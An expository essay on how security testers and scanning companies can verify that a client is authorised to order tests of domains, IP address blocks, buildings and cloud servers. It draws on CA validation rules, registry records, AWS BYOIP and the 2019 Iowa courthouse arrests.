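CAs may reuse an earlier domain validation for a limited time instead of repeating the check for every certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shortens that period in stages. The argument for the change is that a certificate records what was true on one day and becomes less reliable as domains expire or change hands. No member voted against the ballot, though five CAs abstained.

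The ballot also shortens the life of the certificates themselves. Adding the two periods gives the longest possible gap between a check and the expiry of a certificate that relies on it:

| From | Oldest validation a CA may reuse | Longest certificate | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
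| 15 March 2029 | 10 days | 47 days | 57 days |

Some CAs are stricter. DigiCert doesn't reuse domain validations for its basic certificates, which confirm only control of a domain.

Frequent checks would be tedious if someone had to publish a new token each time, so in October 2025 the Forum approved a persistent record that the customer can leave in place. For Pellworth, it might look like this:

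```
_validation-persist.pellworth.example.   IN   TXT   "authority.example; accounturi=https://authority.example/acct/123; persistUntil=1798761600"
```

The record contains the CA's domain, the account that may obtain certificates, and an optional end date (here 1 January 2027, written as a Unix timestamp). The CA has to look for the record again once its last check is more than ten days old, so deleting the record stops new certificates within ten days.

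Scanning companies could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Their current instructions don't limit how long a check stays valid, whereas a CA may now rely on one for at most 200 days.

### Certificates compared with scans

A CA only needs to establish control of the domain before issuing a basic certificate, because the certificate certifies nothing else. If Pellworth proves control of help.pellworth.example and gets a certificate for it, the certificate is correct even though a vendor runs the software. But the same proof doesn't show that the vendor has consented to a scan. Checking from multiple locations wouldn't help, because every location would find the same genuine token.

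The Forum also treats an applicant's parent company, subsidiaries and affiliates as part of the applicant when a CA validates a domain. Pellworth and Tarndale would therefore count as one applicant. That may be reasonable for a certificate, but applying the rule to scanning would mean assuming that Pellworth's security manager can consent to a test of Tarndale's systems.

CAs also have some chance to correct a mistake. Public logs list the certificates that CAs issue, so Pellworth can watch for one that it didn't request. In some circumstances the CA must then revoke the certificate within 24 hours. The Forum considers relying on revocation alone untenable, because browsers can't always get a timely answer about a certificate's status and CAs don't always revoke on time. Birge-Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can do serious damage within a couple of hours. Still, the attacker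 usually has to divert visitors to a fake site as well, and the certificate eventually expires.

A scan of the wrong target does its harm while it runs. The scanning company can stop sending packets, but it can't undo an outage or take back a report that a stranger has read. No public log of scans exists for Pellworth to monitor, so its staff may first learn of the mistake from their own alarms. A scanning company therefore has a stronger reason than a CA to get the check right beforehand and to repeat it just before the tools run.

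On the other hand, fewer people have a reason to divert traffic to fool a scanning service. A thief who wants a certificate that browsers accept has to get it from a CA, but someone who wants to scan Pellworth can download a free scanner that requires no proof. The attacker might still want a commercial service for its better tools, or to make the traffic appear to come from a respectable company, but those are weaker motives than stealing from a cryptocurrency exchange.

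Repeating the check as the scan begins would also make some diversions pointless. Suppose an attacker passes a file check by diverting the main site's traffic. If the diversion is still running when the scan begins, the scan hits the attacker's server, and if it has ended, the file is missing and the repeated check fails. This works only when the check and the scan take the same route. With a TXT record, the attacker could divert just the DNS lookups, supply the token and return Pellworth's real address, so the scan would still reach Pellworth. DNSSEC and checking from several locations would therefore still be useful.

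The scanning companies' instructions mostly explain where to put the token. Customers would probably have to ask whether the company looks for it from several locations or rejects DNS answers with bad signatures. It would be more useful to ask first how long a verification lasts and which names it covers, because a sold domain or a forgotten payment page is more likely to misdirect a scan than a diverted route is.

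## Address blocks and the records of the regional internet registries

Tokens show control of a name, but some requesters want a range of addresses tested. If Pellworth's security manager orders a scan of 192.0.2.0/24, the tester gets 256 addresses, many of which may have no website to hold a token file and no domain name to hold a token record. Public registries list who holds each block of addresses, so the tester can at least check whether Pellworth holds this one. Cloud companies go further and ask customers to prove that they control the block's registry entry.

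### How a block reaches its user

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the world's IP addresses and distributes blocks of them to five regional internet registries: AfriNIC for Africa, APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, ARIN for the US, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, LACNIC for Latin America, and the RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East. The registries pass smaller blocks to internet providers and to organizations that run their own networks. Providers then divide their blocks among customers, some of whom are providers themselves.

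ARIN's *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2026) uses a different word for each step. An *allocation* is a block that ARIN issues directly. A *reallocation* is part of a provider's block that the provider passes to an organization that will distribute it further, and a *reassignment* is a part that the recipient keeps for its own use. The provider files the record of a reallocation or reassignment, according to ARIN's *Which SWIP Type Is Right For You?* (2018). (SWIP, the Shared Whois Project, is ARIN's system for these reports.)

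Anyone can look up an address through RDAP, the successor to the WHOIS protocol. The record shows the address range, its holder, the dates of registration and last change, and the block's status, meaning whether the registry issued it directly or a provider passed it on. It also links to contacts and may include comments from the holder.

### Three lookups

These are ARIN's records for three real blocks:

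| | Apple | Comcast | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First address | 17.0.0.0 | 69.253.0.0 | 35.71.64.0 |
| Last address | 17.255.255.255 | 69.253.255.255 | 35.95.255.255 |
| Number of addresses | 16.8 million | 65,536 | 1.6 million |
| Status | Direct allocation | Reassigned | Direct allocation |
| Organization listed | Apple Inc. | Comcast Cable Communications, Inc. | Amazon Technologies Inc. |
| Contacts linked | Apple's | The upstream provider's | Amazon's |
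| Registered | April 1990 | June 2005 | April 2019 |
| Last updated | April 2025 | June 2005 | February 2024 |

ARIN lists Apple as the direct holder of its block, with no provider in between. ARIN now creates a record for an organization only if an authorized contact requests it and ARIN can validate the organization. The name is therefore good evidence of who holds the block. A tester could also call one of the listed contacts and ask whether the company ordered the test. Once a year, ARIN emails the administrative, technical, network-operations and abuse contacts of direct holders and gives them 60 days to confirm or correct their details.

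ARIN lists Comcast as a customer to whom a provider reassigned part of a larger block, JUMPSTART-4. A tester would have to look up the larger block's holder separately. The record has no contacts of its own, which suggests a "simple" reassignment, in which ARIN doesn't link the customer's name to any organization or contact in its database. The name's reliability then depends on the provider that entered it. A "detailed" reassignment provides better evidence, because ARIN rejects the request unless the customer already has a record with a validated contact, and it emails all the customer's contacts about the request. But the rules require only the customer's name. ARIN (2018) proposed saying so explicitly because some organizations thought they had to file a detailed record for every customer. The yearly check of contacts also excludes customers who received their addresses by reassignment.

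A tester would find a record like Amazon's for many cloud servers. ARIN lists Amazon as the holder of all 1.6 million addresses and doesn't list any tenants. ARIN's contact record for network operations at EC2, Amazon's virtual-server service, also leads to Amazon's staff rather than the tenant.

ARIN's rules don't require a cloud company to list most of its tenants. A provider has to register a reassignment only if it covers eight or more addresses, and many tenants need just one. The rules also don't count "incidental or transient use" by third parties as a reassignment, an exception that seems to cover a server rented for an afternoon. When registration is required, the provider has seven days to make it visible, and a tenant that brief would be gone by then.

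Pellworth's API has the same problem. The record for 198.51.100.24 would list the cloud provider whether Pellworth, a competitor or no one was using the address. The lookup is still worth doing because it shows the tester that another company owns the hardware and may have its own rules about testing.

### Why a matching name is weak evidence

A registry record can show that an address block belongs to a company, but not that the person requesting a scan represents that company. Suppose an impostor emails a testing company, claiming to be Pellworth's security manager, and orders a scan of 192.0.2.0/24. The tester looks up the block and finds Pellworth's name, but the record is public, so the impostor could have read it before writing the email.

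To make that connection, the requester has to do something that requires access to Pellworth's account at the registry. Adding a new value to the record would work like publishing a token in DNS. A digital signature is better, because the requester can sign a message that specifies what they are asking for.

### How AWS turns a lookup into a proof

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers bring their own address blocks and use them for servers in its data centers. AWS then announces the routes to those blocks, so it has a strong reason to check that each block belongs to the customer who brings it. If it accepted a block from the wrong customer, it would divert somebody else's traffic, much as the Princeton researchers did in their attacks on certificate authorities.

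Part of the check uses a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a signed statement that lists the networks that may announce an address block. ROAs help networks filter out announcements that divert traffic. They belong to RPKI, a certificate system that follows the distribution of addresses from the registries to the holders.

AWS's *Prerequisites for BYOIP in Amazon EC2* covers the preparation, and AWS's *Onboard your address range for use in Amazon EC2* covers the request itself. For Pellworth, the steps would be:

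1. Pellworth creates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a certificate that it signs itself. The name in the certificate doesn't matter to AWS.
2. Pellworth pastes the certificate into the registry's record for the block. At ARIN it goes in the public comments, at the RIPE NCC in a description field, and at APNIC in the remarks.
3. Pellworth creates a route-origin statement that lets AWS's networks, numbers 16509 and 14618, announce the block. AWS may need up to 24 hours to see it.
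4. Pellworth writes a one-line message with its AWS account number, the block and an expiry date, and signs it with the private key.
5. Pellworth sends AWS the message and the signature. Most requests take less than two hours, but some take up to a week.

The message might look like this:

```
1|aws|123456789012|192.0.2.0/24|20261231|SHA256|RSAPSS
```

The last two items are the methods used for the signature. ARIN also tells its members that AWS requires both the route-origin statement and the certificate in the record.

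AWS's pages differ on whether AWS or the registry checks the signature, but AWS is more plausible because RDAP only lets outsiders read records. *Bring your own IP addresses (BYOIP) to Amazon EC2* describes AWS querying the registry's records to verify control, and an AWS troubleshooting page lists AWS's inability to verify the signature with the certificate in the record among the causes of failure. The onboarding page, however, says that the registry checks the signature.

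The route-origin statement alone would not be enough. As Edge Cloud's *Hands-on with AWS Bring your own IP addresses (BYOIP) in Amazon EC2* (2022) points out, it can't link a block to one account, because it identifies AWS's network, which all AWS customers share. Without the signed message, a second customer could wait for Pellworth's statement to appear and then claim the block first. That customer can copy Pellworth's certificate from the public record but can't sign a message without the private key. Copying Pellworth's signed message doesn't help either, because it contains Pellworth's account number.

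A trick like the fake speed badge could still partly succeed. A fraudster might persuade whoever manages Pellworth's registry account to paste in a certificate "for route monitoring". The certificate would look like a long string of meaningless characters to the manager, and the fraudster could have put any name in it. But the fraudster would also need a route-origin statement for AWS's networks, and a manager who had never heard of a move to AWS might well ask why.

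Pellworth can delete the certificate once AWS has accepted the block, but it must keep the route-origin statement. AWS reserves the right to stop announcing the block if the statement becomes invalid, so the holder still has a way to withdraw permission, as with a persistent DNS record.

AWS also offers an alternative that needs no certificate in the registry record and no signed message. In AWS's *Tutorial* on delegated RPKI, the customer submits a request file from AWS through its registry account and returns the registry's response to AWS. AWS can then create and renew route-origin statements for the customer, and it checks new address blocks against the list of those the delegation covers. Like AWS's other method, Microsoft's Azure requires a signed authorization message and validates ownership through the registry, according to the comparison website IPv4Center.

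### What a scanning company could copy

A scanning company could adopt AWS's method with little change. Pellworth would put a certificate in its registry record and sign a message containing its scanner account, the address block, and the test dates. The signed message would be better evidence than an email to the scanner's staff, and unlike a DNS token, it would include the scope of the test.

But the signature would come from whoever controls the address block, who may not run the machines in it. Tarndale's website is at 198.51.100.77, which belongs to a hosting company. The hosting company could sign a request to scan that address, along with every other customer's server in its block, without telling any of them. Tarndale's IT contractor could not sign for the address.

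Even customers with substantial blocks may be unable to sign route-origin statements for them. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2026.7* (2026), a company with blocks from Cogent, a large carrier, complains that it has to ask the direct holder for each statement, although ARIN's records list the blocks under the company's name and its own network announces them. Another customer raised the problem in 2023, and ARIN told the company that it was still investigating and would consult its community in the coming months. Until that changes, an organization that runs the machines at such addresses may have to rely on its carrier for the strongest proof.

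Leasing causes the same mismatch. If Pellworth leased its block to a games company, Pellworth could still log in to the registry and sign, though the games company would run every server. The record would show the games company only if Pellworth filed a reassignment.

### Signing a scope letter

Penetration testers usually work from a signed scope letter that lists what they may test and when. An ink signature doesn't show that the addresses in the letter belong to the signer. *A Profile for RPKI Signed Checklists (RSCs)* (Snijders, Harrison and Maddison, 2022) sets out an internet standard, RFC 9323, that could help by letting the holder of an address block sign any file, such as a scope letter, with a certificate for that block.

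Pellworth would first run the letter through a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint from the file's contents. It would then create and sign a checklist containing the fingerprint and the block 192.0.2.0/24. The tester checks that the certificate is valid and covers that block, then calculates the letter's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the checklist. If someone had changed an address or a date in the letter, the fingerprints would not match.

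Checklists are not published in RPKI's public repositories, so Pellworth could keep its test confidential. Snijders and colleagues leave the means of delivery open, and a USB stick is one of their suggestions. Each checklist must have its own certificate and key pair, which would let Pellworth revoke one without affecting the others. The tester should therefore check for a revocation just before starting.

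The format allows only one signer per checklist. If a test covered blocks with different holders, each holder would have to produce its own checklist. For Pellworth's eight assets, a checklist would cover only the main site, because the others are at addresses that belong to someone else.

APNIC's *RPKI Signed Checklists (RSCs)* (2023) says a valid signature means that "somebody with authority to route 192.0.2.0/24" signed the files. This is a weakness for a scope letter because the signature doesn't identify who signed.

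### The identity objection

Bush and Housley (2022), in *The 'I' in RPKI Does Not Stand for Identity*, object to using RPKI in this way. Their RFC 9255, also an internet standard, prohibits using RPKI credentials to authenticate "real-world documents or transactions", which would include a scope letter. In their very similar example, a company called Bill's Bait and Sushi uses its RPKI key to sign a letter authorizing someone else to install its hardware. They call this technically possible but "neither appropriate nor meaningful".

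Bush and Housley give several reasons not to treat an RPKI signature as proof of identity or authority. RPKI certificates deliberately don't identify anyone, partly because vouching for identities would expose the issuers to liability. The certificate issuer usually keeps the private key, so a signature mostly shows that someone could log in to the holder's account. That person might be the holder, an IT supplier or an unrelated business. In a large company, the employee who manages addresses often has no authority over anything else, and Bush and Housley doubt that such an employee could even authorize access to the company's servers. Address blocks also change hands, which makes it hard to decide later whether an old signature still counts.

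Pellworth's network administrator may be able to sign for 192.0.2.0/24 without having any right to let outsiders attack the online shop's database. Snijders and colleagues warn in their own standard that nobody has verified the contents of a checklist, and that the recipient may assume nothing about the signer except control of the certificate issuer that produced the checklist.

Bush and Housley go further and argue that once someone has verified the signer's authority by other means, an RPKI signature adds no authenticity. That seems right about the signer but not about the list of addresses. Suppose Pellworth's chief executive signs a scope letter in front of the tester, but an assistant has typed 203.0.113.0/24 instead of 192.0.2.0/24. The tester has no reason to doubt the executive's identity or authority, yet the letter authorizes an attack on someone else's network. Pellworth could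 not produce a valid checklist for that block, so asking for one would expose the mistake.

A tester could therefore use the checklist to check the addresses and get permission separately, from a person whose authority the tester has confirmed. The objection doesn't apply to AWS's procedure because AWS, like a certificate authority, only needs to establish control.

### Old, missing and mistaken records

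Reassignment records can be years out of date. Providers used to have a reason to keep them current, because ARIN wanted to see how they had used their existing addresses before it issued more. Even then, compliance was patchy. In *SWIP and Rwhois in the Real World* (Lewis, 2005), a network engineer reports that some providers filed their records, some caught up only before their next request, and some never did. ARIN has since run out of freely available IPv4 addresses, and providers are now less motivated to register reassignments, according to a draft policy (ARIN, 2024). The draft would have reminded providers of their duty to register reassignments and given them 14 days to do so instead of seven, but ARIN abandoned it in August 2025.

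Removing an old record is mainly up to the former customer. Under ARIN's *Requesting Removal of Stale Reassignment and Reallocation Records*, the customer first asks the provider, then asks again with a copy to ARIN, and can ask ARIN for help if five business days pass without a response. ARIN then deletes the record unless the provider confirms that it is correct. A company that left its provider years ago has little reason to do any of this. If Pellworth once used eight addresses from a provider and a dental clinic has them now, a tester might find Pellworth's name in the record and scan the clinic. The date of the last update doesn't show whether a record is still correct. The Comcast record hasn't changed since 2005, but it could still be correct.

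Some records are hard to find or leave out the customer's name. Providers in ARIN's region may publish reassignments in their own directories, so a tester who checks only ARIN's record may find the provider but not the customer. For residential customers, these directories may show only the city, state, postal code and country. Organizations may also hide all but one of their contacts.

Proofs of control are not available everywhere. AWS's EC2 instructions accept blocks from ARIN, the RIPE NCC and APNIC. Its tutorial on delegated RPKI adds LACNIC, but AfriNIC appears on neither list. AWS also requires a block to have at least 256 IPv4 addresses and be registered to a business or institution. Pellworth's block would just qualify, but a small firm with eight addresses would not.

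A registry can also make a mistake that no signature would reveal. *Accidental ARIN Reallocation* (Lauer, 2025), a post to a mailing list of network operators, describes how ARIN gave another customer a block that Lauer's company, GalaxyGate, was using. After an alert suggested that another network had hijacked the block, Lauer logged in to ARIN and found it missing from his account. The other customer was already announcing it. ARIN's chief executive, John Curran, explained that staff still tracked that pool of addresses partly by hand and had mistaken the block for a free one. Removing the block from GalaxyGate had also deleted its route-origin statement. ARIN now requires a second review before it takes any block away from an organization.

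Until ARIN corrected the error, the other customer could presumably have passed a check like AWS's in good faith, because the registry listed it as the holder. A tester's best clue would have been the registration date, if the record showed that a block full of working servers had been registered to a new holder only days before.

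## The Iowa courthouse test and the limits of a signed scope letter

Penetration testers who enter buildings carry a copy of their signed scope letter in case somebody challenges them. In September 2019, two testers broke into an Iowa courthouse on behalf of the state's court system and showed the police their letter. The letter was genuine, but the county sheriff arrested them, arguing that the state had no authority to let anyone break into a county building.

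### Scope letters and rules of engagement

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide written by experienced testers, separates the scope of a test from its rules of engagement. The scope defines what the testers will test, and the rules define how (PTES, *Pre-engagement Interactions*). NIST (2008) describes the rules as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before the test starts. PTES also requires a "Permission to Test" document, in which the customer acknowledges the planned activities and accepts that they may make systems unstable. Testing shouldn't begin until the customer has signed it.

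For a test of Pellworth's main site, the documents might contain the following:

| Item | Pellworth's entry |
|---|---|
| Targets | pellworth.example, at 192.0.2.10 |
| Methods | Vulnerability scans and attempts to exploit what they find |
| Dates | 2 to 6 November 2026, from 22:00 to 05:00 |
| Exclusions | Denial-of-service tests, the help desk, the payment page |
| Emergency contacts | Two technical staff and one senior manager, reachable day and night |
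| Signatory | The head of IT, with the job title and responsibilities |
| Third-party consents | None for the main site, but the cloud provider's if Pellworth adds the API |

A customer's list of targets doesn't prove that the customer owns them. PTES tells testers to verify at the scoping meeting that the customer owns every target environment, including the DNS server, the email server, the firewall and the hardware under the web servers, because many companies outsource these. It calls this check "imperative" before any attack, and gives the example of a tester who breaks into a machine and later learns that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency. NIST tells testers who receive a list of public addresses to look up who holds them before they begin. It also makes outside testers responsible for ensuring that they have proper authority and for keeping a signed copy of the plan with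 any updates documented.

The client's signature covers only the client. PTES warns that clients "do not speak for their third party providers", so the tester also needs the providers' permission. For tests of buildings, its questionnaire includes questions about whether the client shares the premises, which floors are in scope, whether the guards work for another company, whether they carry weapons, and whether local law allows the testers to pick locks.

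### What the Iowa documents permitted

Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test the computer systems and buildings that protect its court records. Coalfire had done similar work for the courts in 2015. Court officials told a state senate hearing on 4 October 2019 that the earlier tests took place during business hours, in areas the courts controlled, and involved no break-ins. The testers usually plugged a simulated malicious device into a computer, sat down at an empty desk, or followed an employee through a staff entrance. *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary by the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, covers the officials' testimony.

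Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract from the 2015 documents, and the court system's staff did not give it a legal review. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and contractors, invent pretexts, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. It prohibited them from subverting alarms, forcing doors open or entering areas that require protective equipment.

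These terms left at least four questions open:

| Question | In favor of the testers | Against the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Could they enter at night? | They say the client specifically asked for after-hours entry | Tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed the courts' approval, and officials knew of no request |
| Could they open a locked door? | The contract authorized lockpicking | The contract prohibited forcing doors, and officials expected lockpicking only in secure areas that the courts controlled |
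| Could they go anywhere in a courthouse? | The contract excluded parts of the state's own Judicial Building but no part of a county courthouse | The courts occupied only part of the building |
| Could they set off the alarm? | Coalfire says that testing the response was an objective | The contract prohibited subverting alarms |

The court administration at first said that it had not hired Coalfire for "forced entry into a building". But the Associated Press (2019) reported on 20 September that the contract seemed to include planned attempts to break into the courthouses in Dallas and Polk counties. By then Coalfire had acknowledged in a statement that both sides had believed they agreed on the physical tests but had interpreted the scope differently (KGLO, *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins*).

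Some evidence suggests that at least one person at the courts knew about the night visits. On 9 September, two days before the arrests, the testers entered the Judicial Building in Des Moines after hours and left a business card on an employee's desk. The next morning a state employee wrote to them, "I guess I owe you a congratulations", according to McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*. At the hearing, court officials said they had only recently discovered the after-hours entry. Both accounts could be true if the employee never told the officials. The message suggests that the testers had little reason to think their client objected to night visits, but it doesn't show that anyone had approved them in advance, as the contract required.

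### The night of the arrests

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn reached the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel around midnight and found the front door unlocked. They closed it and let it lock to test it in its normal state. They then slipped a plastic cutting board through a crack and worked the latch open. An alarm went off. McAndrew, Coalfire's chief executive, says they tripped it deliberately to test the response.

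The testers waited for the police and showed the deputies their letter, which listed the names and mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm the job. The deputies phoned some of the officials and seemed satisfied. According to McAndrew, one deputy handed the letter back and said, "You guys should be all good to go". The testers stayed to show the deputies how they had got in.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived at about that point. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a reconstruction by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica that gives several reasons for the sheriff's doubts. Leonard regarded opening the door with a tool as forcing it. He also said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One contact listed in the letter hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions.

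The last of these would have worried any careful officer, because the letter named that person as someone who could confirm the test, yet he disputed the part that mattered. Coalfire and the courts could have avoided this by giving everyone on the contact list the same description of the test and asking each to confirm it beforehand.

Leonard also objected, in an email that McAndrew quotes, that the building "belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas County" and that the state had no authority to permit a break-in. A court employee asked him by phone to release the men. McAndrew says that a state employee also asked Leonard not to tell other sheriffs, so that testing could continue elsewhere, but Leonard told all of them.

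DeMercurio and Wynn spent nearly 24 hours in jail before Coalfire posted a $100,000 bond. The initial charges were third-degree burglary, a felony, and possession of burglary tools. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers allege that the sheriff did not tell the magistrate that the state had hired them. They say the magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known.

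### Whose building it was

Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space in them for the state-run courts (Associated Press, 4 October 2019). The Dallas County courthouse also contained county offices unrelated to the courts, and the sheriff's office was responsible for the building's security. Nobody had told county officials about the test.

At the hearing, the county's supervisors, sheriff and attorney reasonably complained that a court system that occupies some rooms in a building had hired people to break in through the front door at night. The sheriff of neighboring Polk County, whose courthouse the testers had also entered, said that deputies responding to an alarm enter assuming a crime may be taking place. They would normally expect notice of a test, so that nobody gets hurt. Senator Amy Sinclair, who chaired the committee, argued that the courts could not authorize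 people to break into buildings they neither owned nor guarded.

Chief Justice Mark Cady had gone to Dallas County the day after the arrests to apologize to Leonard. At the hearing he took full responsibility. By then his court had hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels for an investigation of both courthouse entries, led by its attorneys Nicholas Klinefeldt and Paul Luehr, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation*.

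The firm reported on 10 October. The Associated Press (2019) summarized its findings that day:

- The contract language was ambiguous, and the two sides misunderstood each other about physical tests after business hours.
- The courts had not properly managed or supervised the testing program.
- Neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had acted with deception or ill intent.
- The greatest problem was their failure to consider the effect on the counties, which provide the courthouses' security.

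The firm found that the state courts appeared to have authority to manage security in the areas they oversee inside a county courthouse, but that it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The front door is outside all of those areas. The courts had commissioned the investigation themselves, so the firm's doubts about their authority carry more weight than the same doubts would from the county.

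Court officials testified that they had told Coalfire in 2015 that the judicial branch did not control the courthouses, though they may not have repeated this in 2019. McAndrew later told KrebsOnSecurity that Coalfire hadn't known that the state owned some things and the county others. Coalfire reused the 2015 documents, so it could have been expected to remember what its client had said about the buildings. Chris Nickerson, who runs another security company, blamed Coalfire's planning and contract management for putting the testers at risk. He said that the industry had no written standard that would prompt a newcomer to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agreed. PTES includes a question about whether the building is a shared facility, but not about which public bodies have a say over it.

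McAndrew's defense was that the client chose the locations, put them in the statement of work and confirmed them several times by email and phone. He also said that in hundreds of such tests, this was the first time the letter and calls from the client had not led to his employees' immediate release. That record shows that police usually accept such letters, but not that the signatories were always entitled to give permission, because a signatory's lack of authority goes unnoticed if nobody objects.

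### Charges, lawsuit and settlement

Prosecutors reduced the charges to criminal trespass in late October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. In a joint statement with Coalfire, the county attorney said that continued prosecution would not best serve justice or public safety. The statement called for clear communication about future tests, but the parts that KrebsOnSecurity quotes do not settle whether the entry was lawful. McAndrew had called the prosecution "completely ridiculous" in October. After the charges were dropped, he said that everyone involved had meant well but that some might have made decisions above their level of authority.

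The testers sued the county and its sheriff for negligence, false arrest and defamation (KCCI, *Two men sue Dallas County sheriff for negligence, false arrest, defamation*). On 21 January 2026 they agreed to drop the case for $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* by their lawyer, Diaz (2026). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports the same sum and adds that Leonard still considered the testers' actions illegal. He maintained that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such work.

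The settlement terms that Diaz describes are a payment in exchange for a release and dismissal, with no ruling on who may authorize a test of the courthouse. DeMercurio and Wynn say that the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, and the size of the payment suggests that the county saw a real risk of losing at trial. But the county might have lost over the arrest even if the sheriff was right to doubt the state's authority over the building. A sheriff with that doubt has good reason to stop a test and send the testers away. Jailing two people on burglary charges is much harder to justify when they had waited for the police, identified themselves and named a client who confirmed hiring them.

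Diaz also blames the judicial branch, which he says distanced itself from the testers after the arrests and could not be sued because the legislature had given it immunity. He calls the case a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. As the testers' lawyer, he is not neutral, but the inquiry's finding that the limits of state authority were unclear supports his claim of a turf war.

### A genuine letter from the wrong authority

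The sheriff's reported objections to Coalfire's letter did not include forgery, and the inquiry found no deception by the people behind it. Checking a token, phoning the signatory or comparing signatures would have revealed nothing wrong.

The signatories' authority was doubtful in two ways. Employees in the courts' information technology department signed the contract, and people at that level probably should not have approved covert break-ins on the courts' behalf. Even if they could act for the courts, it was doubtful that the courts could act for the county. The state's court administrator could have fixed the first problem by signing personally, but the second required approval from the county or a court ruling on the limits of the state's authority.

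The telephone check could not reveal the second defect because everyone named in the letter worked for the state. They could confirm that the courts had ordered the test, but not that the county had agreed to it. PTES recommends a list with two technical contacts at each target organization and two at the customer, which may be a different organization, and recommends that everyone on the list receive a copy. To list two contacts at Dallas County, Coalfire would have had to call the county before the test.

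The same thing could happen on a network. Suppose Pellworth's security manager signs a scope letter that includes Tarndale's website but lists only Pellworth's staff as contacts. Tarndale's IT contractor notices the attack and asks the testers for proof that they have permission. The contractor phones the numbers in the letter, and Pellworth's staff truthfully confirm that Pellworth ordered the test, but the contractor still doesn't know whether Tarndale's directors agreed to it. A scanning company's staff would learn no more if they manually verified a target by calling only the customer's own contacts.

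After the charges were dropped, McAndrew said that if a client's chief security officer asked Coalfire to test certain IP addresses, the company would typically treat the request as enough authorization. He had begun to wonder at what point such a request needed a lawyer's review.

### What a digital signature would have changed

If the court administration had signed the letter digitally and published its public key, the deputies could have confirmed at midnight that it was genuine and unaltered, without phoning anyone. If the signature had also covered the contract and the rules of engagement, Leonard would have known he was reading the agreed version. A certificate that stated the signer's job would have made it easier to see that the approval came from the IT department.

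A signed scope file would not have settled whether using a cutting board to open a door counts as force, or whether the courts had approved a test at midnight, because its terms would have been just as ambiguous. The signature also would not have given the state authority over the county's courthouse. It might even have made matters worse if the deputies had mistaken proof of who signed for proof that the signer was entitled to authorize the test.

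Requiring a signature made with an address holder's key can reveal that a requester doesn't hold the address, but a building has no such key. A tester would have to look up the owner in property records and ask who manages the rooms and who guards the doors. Even if Dallas County had such a key, someone would have to decide whether the board of supervisors or the sheriff should hold it. Leonard claimed that only he could authorize a test, so he and the board might not have agreed.

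Getting the county to sign as well would have protected the testers better than a more formal signature from the state. The county could have refused the test, limited it to the courtrooms or asked for a different night. Coalfire would have lost some work, but its employees would not have gone to jail.

Asking the county could spoil the test. Diaz says that the courts wanted to keep it from law enforcement so that the results would be valid, and a sheriff who knows the date of a break-in may post an extra deputy. PTES discusses the same problem with companies that monitor a client's network for attacks. It says that testers may sometimes leave such a company uninformed to measure its response, but that they generally need to notify it when they test equipment it owns. It also says that someone at the target organization should know when tests take place. At the courthouse, the county attorney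 or one supervisor could have approved the test and kept the date from the deputies on duty. That would have preserved most of the surprise, but an armed deputy might still have met the testers in a dark corridor, which is a reason to tell a senior officer too.

On the day of the inquiry's report, Cady ordered stricter rules for testing contracts. A lawyer must review every contract, and the court administrator must approve it personally with input from building security and sheriffs. According to Raccoon Valley Radio, contracts must also state precisely what they permit and prohibit. These rules address both defects in the signatories' authority, as well as the ambiguous wording. The order also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours, which goes further than the dispute required. The courts can no longer use a test like Coalfire's to find out whether a courthouse door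 locks properly at night, even if the county agrees.

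## Tests on rented cloud servers and shared hosting

The Iowa courts used rooms in a building that the county owned and guarded, and nobody had settled beforehand how far the courts' permission extended. A company that rents a cloud server is in a similar position, because it shares the data center, and often the physical machine, with other tenants. But the large cloud providers have published rules on what a tenant may have tested, so most tests don't require contacting the provider. These rules only help if the tenant still rents the server when the test runs.

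### Who controls each layer

Pellworth's API runs on a virtual server at 198.51.100.24. Several layers lie beneath the code that Pellworth wrote:

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | Who can permit a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Runs the software of several tenants | Provider | Provider |
| Network | Carries traffic to and from the servers | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into virtual servers and keeps them apart | Provider | Provider |
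| Managed service, such as a database | Stores data in software that the provider installs and updates | Provider runs the software, Pellworth controls its settings and data | Both, each for its own part |
| Operating system and code on the virtual server | Answers requests from Pellworth's phone app | Pellworth | Pellworth, within the provider's rules |

Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, an old page that still calls Google Workspace "G Suite", divides responsibility in much the same way. Google controls the whole hardware stack, and the customer is responsible for the software on its virtual machines. Google also says it can't see what a customer has installed. A tester who wants to know whether an attack might crash Pellworth's API therefore has to ask Pellworth.

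An attack on one layer can lead to an attack on the next. Suppose a tester exploits a flaw in the API, takes over the virtual server and then looks for a way through the hypervisor. Pellworth can permit the first two steps. The third step requires the provider's permission because it could expose other tenants' data.

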